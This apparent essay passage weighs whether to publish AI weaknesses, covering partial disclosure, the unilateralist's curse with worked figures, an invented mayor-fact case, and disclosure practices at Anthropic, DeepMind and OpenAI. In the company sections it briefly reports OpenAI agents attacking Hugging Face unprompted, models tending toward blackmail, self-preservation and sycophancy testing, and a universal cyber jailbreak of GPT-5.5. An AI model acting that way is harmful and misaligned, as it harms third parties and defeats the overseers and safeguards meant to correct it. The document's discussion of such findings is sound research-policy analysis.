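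MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes nondisclosure as the institute's overall research policy. By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute was turning towards policy and outreach. It is unclear whether the nondisclosure rule still covers its remaining research. No independent safety group appears to have published a comparable policy in 2025 or 2026. Large AI companies have their own rules, but those also protect commercial secrets.

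### Between full release and silence

Researchers can leave out part of a finding, delay publishing it, or share it with fewer people. The Partnership on AI describes many such options, mostly as ways to make misuse harder. They do less to prevent acceleration, because the readers who could speed up AI development the most also have the most skill and money.

**Publishing a symptom without a remedy** lets users and safety researchers know about the failure, but leaves developers to find their own fix. *The Reversal Curse* did this without withholding anything, since it had no remedy to offer. One drawback is that people harmed by the failure also have to wait for a fix. Another is that the delay may be short, especially if AI agents can search for the fix.

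**Withholding test items** makes it harder for developers to measure their progress on the weakness. It also stops them training on the exact questions, which keeps the test useful for longer. But outsiders can't fully check the results. Authors can partly solve this by releasing a sample large enough to check the method but too small to train on. Withholding works best when the items took months to write. It would have been almost pointless for the reversal curse, because anyone can use a chatbot to generate test items about fictional celebrities.

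Authors can **delay** a paper until a safeguard is ready, until a fixed date that they announce, or until some event, such as another group getting close to publishing the same result. Waiting for another group is probably the most useful against acceleration, because by then the paper gives developers little that they wouldn't soon have anyway. But the authors have to find out what the other group is doing, and they may lose the credit, which matters most to people early in their careers.

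The Partnership on AI has considered a technical solution to the problem of credit. Researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, which is a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the paper from the hash, but once the researchers release the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file existed when the hash was published. This proves who had the result first, but a hiring committee can't judge an unreleased paper from its hash.

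**Sharing with selected groups** keeps some of the benefits of outside criticism. But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and those left out may reasonably complain about favoritism. Leaks also become more likely as the group grows. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, Conjecture's method gives a 77% chance that five people all keep it and a 60% chance that ten do.

**Publishing quietly** means releasing the full result under a plain title, without a memorable name or a social media thread. Developers who search for the result will find it, but it is less likely to lead anyone to prioritize the problem. Unfortunately, safety researchers are also less likely to notice it.

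Researchers who **stop a project early** have fewer results to keep secret. Some researchers argue that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing, and that there is usually something safer to work on. But researchers may not know how much a finding matters until they have investigated it. The reversal curse team found the failure by accident, so they could only have stopped after finding it. And if a team abandons a project without telling anyone, other groups can still start the same one.

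### When several groups have the same finding

An author who decides not to publish cannot stop others from publishing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes situations in which several people can each take an action alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether publishing was a mistake, but the staff's judgment alone was enough to override everyone else's.

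The mathematical version assumes that publishing has some true value V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each group estimates this value with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The chance that a single group wrongly publishes something harmful is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. If N groups have the finding, the chance that at least one publishes is

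P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. Then p is about 16%, and the chance of publication rises quickly with the number of groups:

| Groups with the finding | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

These groups all want the best outcome, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest estimate alone determines whether the work is published.

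#### Being more cautious

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a group with a finding can ask what publishing it would be worth if every other group had looked at the same finding and decided not to publish. Its decision matters most in that case, because if another group publishes, the finding is out anyway.

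Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious groups should be if, before they look at the evidence, publication is as likely to be good as bad. With two groups, each should publish only if it estimates the paper's value at above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1. In the example with four groups, the higher threshold would cut the chance of a harmful publication from 50% to 9%, while a good paper with a true value of +1 would still be published 94% of the time.

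However, all four groups have to follow the rule. If only one does, the chance of a harmful publication falls only from 50% to 42%. This is a serious limitation in AI research, because the model assumes that every group is trying to do what is best for everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, wanted to help researchers improve language models, so they had no obvious reason to hold back work that might help.

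The groups could also talk to each other, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that whether to share information may be the question in dispute. Asking whether another group has a finding can reveal it, just as asking an adviser can. The groups can instead agree to follow a common decision even if some of them think it is wrong. In principle, any rule that gives the decision to one member would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, but an existing institution would be more acceptable. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for that danger. AI research has no well-established equivalent for findings that might speed up progress in capabilities.

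#### Is the curse real?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only those who fail to allow for it, though people often treat it as a flaw in acting alone. The calculation with four groups supports this, because the groups make far fewer mistakes once they raise their thresholds. But real authors may not know how many other groups have the finding, so they can't tell how far to raise their thresholds.

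There is also little historical evidence that people should defer to the group. The three philosophers concede in the published version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), that the record does not clearly support their principle, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. This may be because people who talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If all safety researchers overestimate the danger of publishing, the most optimistic group may be closest to the truth.

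A rule against acting alone can also stop good papers from being published. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises when any one member can block something good. Conjecture lets each person on a private project veto publication. Suppose such a project has five members, publication has a true value of +1, and the members' errors are the same as before. There is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly object, even before the outside advisers vote. A veto therefore blocks many good papers as well as harmful ones, so it makes sense only if a harmful paper would do much more damage than a good one would do good.

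### A worked decision

Suppose a small safety group discovers that language models have trouble updating facts they learned early in training. The group trained models on text about 500 fictional towns. In the first tenth of the text, each town had one mayor, and in the rest it had another. The models kept naming the first mayor, and larger ones did no better. The group also found a remedy that works in small models, which is to repeat the corrections near the end of training. (The whole finding is invented.)

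The group can answer the first three questions below by itself. It should do so before asking anyone else, because asking reveals part of the finding.

| Question | Supposed answer | Answer that would change the decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the paper give a developer? | A symptom, a test and a remedy | Only a symptom | Publish everything |
| How much would a fix be worth? | Unknown, because the group has tried its remedy only on facts | It also lets models keep learning new skills | Withhold the test and the remedy |
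| Who needs to know? | Safety teams, because early habits might survive later safety training | Hardly anyone | Wait until the value of a fix is clear |
| Do developers already know? | They know that models give outdated answers, but not why | Several companies have a test and a fix | Publish everything |
| Who else has the finding? | Nobody, as far as the group can tell | Another group is about to publish it | Publish the symptom now |

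Given the assumed answers, the group should publish the symptom and a sample of the towns, but hold back the fix while it investigates the fix's value. If the fix only corrects outdated facts, the group can release it too. Developers would gain little from it, because a model with web search can already look up the current mayor.

A remedy that helped models keep learning could let a company update one model for years instead of repeatedly training new ones, which might save enough to bring later capabilities forward. The group would have to withhold both the remedy and the test, because an AI company could use the test to search for the same remedy. The group could still warn safety teams that early habits may survive later training, without describing the experiment in detail.

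The safety benefit also needs evidence. The experiment was about mayors, and training may still remove a harmful habit from a model that names the wrong mayor. The group could train a small model early on to have a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a rhyme, then train it to stop and see whether the rhymes come back. If they don't, the group has much less reason to publish before it knows how useful a fix would be.

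To find out what developers know, the group could ask a former employee whether companies test how well their models replace outdated facts. The group can ask this without mentioning early training, which is the new part of its work. If several companies already have a fix, the group's remedy would mainly help smaller developers catch up.

If the group learns that others have the same finding and are deliberately keeping quiet, it should contact them before publishing, since they may know of a danger it has missed. If it can't reach them, it should publish only if the benefits seem clearly larger than the harm. But if another group has a paper due next week, keeping the symptom secret would delay its publication by only a week, so the group only has to decide whether to release the remedy.

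## What do AI companies publish about their models' weaknesses?

The group in the mayor example gets nothing from a remedy that it keeps secret, but an AI company that made the same discovery could use the remedy in its next model without telling anyone. Its rivals and the public would still go without the finding, but this slows AI progress less than secrecy by an outside group, which leaves everyone without it. If the company already has the most capable model, its secrecy may hardly slow progress in the most advanced models.

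A company also has more to lose than an outside group by publishing a weakness, because the weakness is usually in a model it sells. It can wait more easily too, since it can profit from the finding in the meantime, while an outside group that waits may lose the credit to someone else.

Publishing research can help AI companies attract investors and talented researchers, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review. Papers about successes probably do this better than papers about failures.

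### Anthropic's rule on capabilities work

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at any kind of task, for example by making them more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests how well those methods work and looks for their limits. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The sentence was still on its website in July 2026.

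Whether the rule covers a project depends on how Anthropic labels it. One of Anthropic's examples of alignment science was the use of influence functions to study how large models generalize. Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of word order in that work, and Anthropic let them publish it along with a possible cause. A fix for the same weakness might have counted as capabilities research, in which case outsiders would have learned about the weakness but not that Anthropic could fix it.

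Anthropic also gives up little by following the rule, since a company that cared only about profit would keep the same research secret. Its decision to hold back the first version of Claude is better evidence that it worried about acceleration. Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

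Critics doubt that this restraint lasted. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. According to the critic, it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

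*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies, including Anthropic, must improve their models more slowly. This is much broader than the 2023 rule, which limits what Anthropic gives to other developers. Amodei's reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination between governments.

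In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic can influence other companies more if it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He wants competitors to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that when Anthropic races to build more powerful AI, others race too. If he is right, the models Anthropic releases probably speed up AI development more than its unpublished papers would have.

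### Papers held back at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to a summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals and some papers had to wait six months.

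Managers stopped other papers completely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons with competitors that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions work that showed Google's models performing worse. All four accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so their agreement doesn't make the claim more likely.

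DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics. It acknowledged that its policy had changed and attributed this to its 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. ITdaily reports no response from DeepMind to the claim about unflattering papers.

Later publications rule out a complete ban. In 2026, researchers at DeepMind described how Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reverse newly learned facts, and a team at Google Research reported how often Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall facts it had stored. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was no longer Google's newest model, and it was already well known in the field that autoregressive models had trouble with reversals, so Google lost little by admitting that its model did too. A paper in which Google's newest model clearly did worse than a competitor's would be better evidence against the newspaper's claim.

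Some researchers left DeepMind because of the restrictions, and one anonymous researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer". The head of Iris.ai, a Norwegian AI company, criticized the policy, warning that it would hold back technological advances. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might consider that a benefit.

### OpenAI and the open-weight developers

OpenAI has published at least one set of figures that could help its competitors. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, tracks how well the company's models predict text after their initial training and before finetuning. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

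OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, for which lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's figures although they came out almost three years apart, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens could distort the comparison. Even if he is right, OpenAI admitted to this slow period only after scores had started improving again with GPT-5.3.

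Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this, and wants companies to agree on limits to development based partly on perplexity. The figures show how far OpenAI has come but not how a rival could catch up. They could still speed up AI development if a rival saw that it was behind and worked faster.

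Developers who release their models' weights can't hide as much. Outsiders can finetune a model on invented facts, test whether it recalls them in both directions and examine its design. Some of these developers also publish disappointing results. MiniMax reported that learned attention sinks had not clearly helped its model, and Meta's reverse training paper included tests where its fix barely worked. Companies behind the leaders have less of a lead to protect, and DeepSeek even described its V4 model as three to six months behind them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

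But these developers are also selective about what they publish. Moonshot explained changes to the design of Kimi K3 but not its training recipes, which could easily include a fix for the reversal curse.

### Reports on new models

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card or model card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Sometimes the card comes late. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming" but had not published one a week later (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google said it had tested the model before release. OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of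 ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

Companies' safety tests mostly look for weaknesses other than the reversal curse. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results of tests they had run on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists what they looked for, including sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, but judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well at resisting jailbreaks but were generally aware of their own uncertainty. These tests could all miss a wrong answer caused by the reversal curse.

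Both companies added that the models they had released since the tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, improved on the ones tested. It is easier for a company to admit a weakness when it already has a better model.

Outsiders learned about a serious weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not confirm that it had been fixed. Before the model's release in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. After six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not run the tests needed to check this. The publication Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the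 model was safe to release.

Some omissions protect users, since the exact wording of a working jailbreak would mainly help attackers. *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (Anews, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were the least transparent and that developers disclosed little about how they had trained them. Protecting users does not explain the missing training details, and without them a reader can learn that a model fails but not work out why.

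### Who decides what outside evaluators publish?

Evaluators who work inside a company could tell the public about weaknesses that the company would otherwise keep secret. In September 2026, Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals.

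Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major cuts.

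By 15 October, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its offices and internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined cuts. METR may question those cuts in public but can't reveal what was removed. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need approval to publish.

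Even METR may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold it, since a competitor could copy a good design. But the fixes for attention sinks show that some weaknesses come from the architecture. METR could observe such a weakness in a model's behavior without being able to identify the cause.

Some of OpenAI's changes to a report on the Hugging Face attack are harder to explain as protection of trade secrets. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which also draws on Reuters, says that OpenAI removed nonpublic information and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. Removing the information could protect trade secrets, but a softer tone could only help OpenAI's reputation. The changes may also have been ordinary editing, and researchers said the main findings stayed the same.

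### Three reasons to keep quiet

A company may withhold a paper to avoid speeding up AI development, to keep an advantage over its rivals or to avoid embarrassment. These motives look the same to outsiders, because in each case no paper appears. In an earlier forum post, *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, the writer suspected that DeepMind was publishing less and praised it for not adding to an arms race. The scientists who spoke to the *Financial Times* thought their employer was protecting its competitive position.

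The motives would lead a company to act differently in some situations:

| What the company has | To avoid acceleration | To keep an advantage | To avoid embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that improves models in general | Withhold it and delay using it | Withhold it and use it at once | Publish it |
| A failure in its own model that others have already described in similar models | Publish it | Publish it | Withhold it |
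| A new failure in a rival's model, whose repair would make that model more capable | Withhold it | Withhold it | Publish it |

The first row is the most useful for distinguishing concern about acceleration from commercial interest. A company that keeps a method secret from its rivals but builds it into its next product still moves the frontier forward. Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude is one of the few known cases in which a company seems to have delayed using something it had developed. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much.

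Avoiding embarrassment seems the most likely motive for DeepMind's reported treatment of unflattering comparisons, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build a better model from a table in which Gemini loses. ITdaily also reports that DeepMind blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile". This is a fourth motive, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a wish not to help a rival repair its model.

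Lockwood quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei says that Anthropic has "broadcasted model behaviors more loudly" when they were especially concerning, such as a tendency to blackmail. An admission like this can hurt a company's reputation, but it also suggests that the model is powerful, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype. Failing to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son only makes a model look stupid. Companies may therefore be quicker to publicize alarming behavior than dull failures, even though other developers may learn more about what to fix from the dull ones.

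The best evidence of why a company withheld a paper would be the reasons its reviewers wrote down when they rejected it. Former employees can describe those decisions, but those whose papers were rejected may judge the reviewers harshly. The timing of a later release is also evidence. If a company publishes an old failure as soon as it has a better model, it was probably avoiding embarrassment. If it publishes a method once its rivals have found it, it could have been protecting its lead or trying not to speed them up. A fixed six-month delay fits commercial motives slightly better, because a company worried about speeding up AI progress would want the delay to depend on how much the paper could help other developers.

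### What outsiders can't check

Researchers outside the companies may publish a weakness that every leading developer already knows about. We only know that people at Anthropic and Meta had noticed the reversal curse because both companies allowed papers about it to be published. If they had kept those papers private, Berglund and colleagues might still seem to have been among the first to notice it. Any count of independent discoveries is therefore a minimum, and it probably misses more as companies publish less.

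A paper about a weakness could do harm even if each AI company probably knows about the weakness already, because it may still be new to one of them. Suppose there are three leading developers, and each has an 80% chance of knowing. If the chances are independent, all three know only 51% of the time, so the paper has a 49% chance of telling at least one of them something new. If each has a 50% chance of knowing, the paper's chance rises to 88%. The real chances of telling a company something new are probably lower, because the companies run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so if one knows about a weakness, the others are more likely to know too.

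Better records could show how often outsiders tell companies something new. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies store their findings in private repositories that record the date of each entry. An evaluator inside a company could take a hundred weaknesses that outsiders had published in the past year, count how many were in its repository before publication, and publish only that number. The lower the number, the more reason outside authors would have to worry about informing the company.

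The total wouldn't reveal any methods, so a company could hardly object that it gave away trade secrets. The company might still refuse, because the evaluator would see from the same records which harmful failures the company had known about and not fixed.
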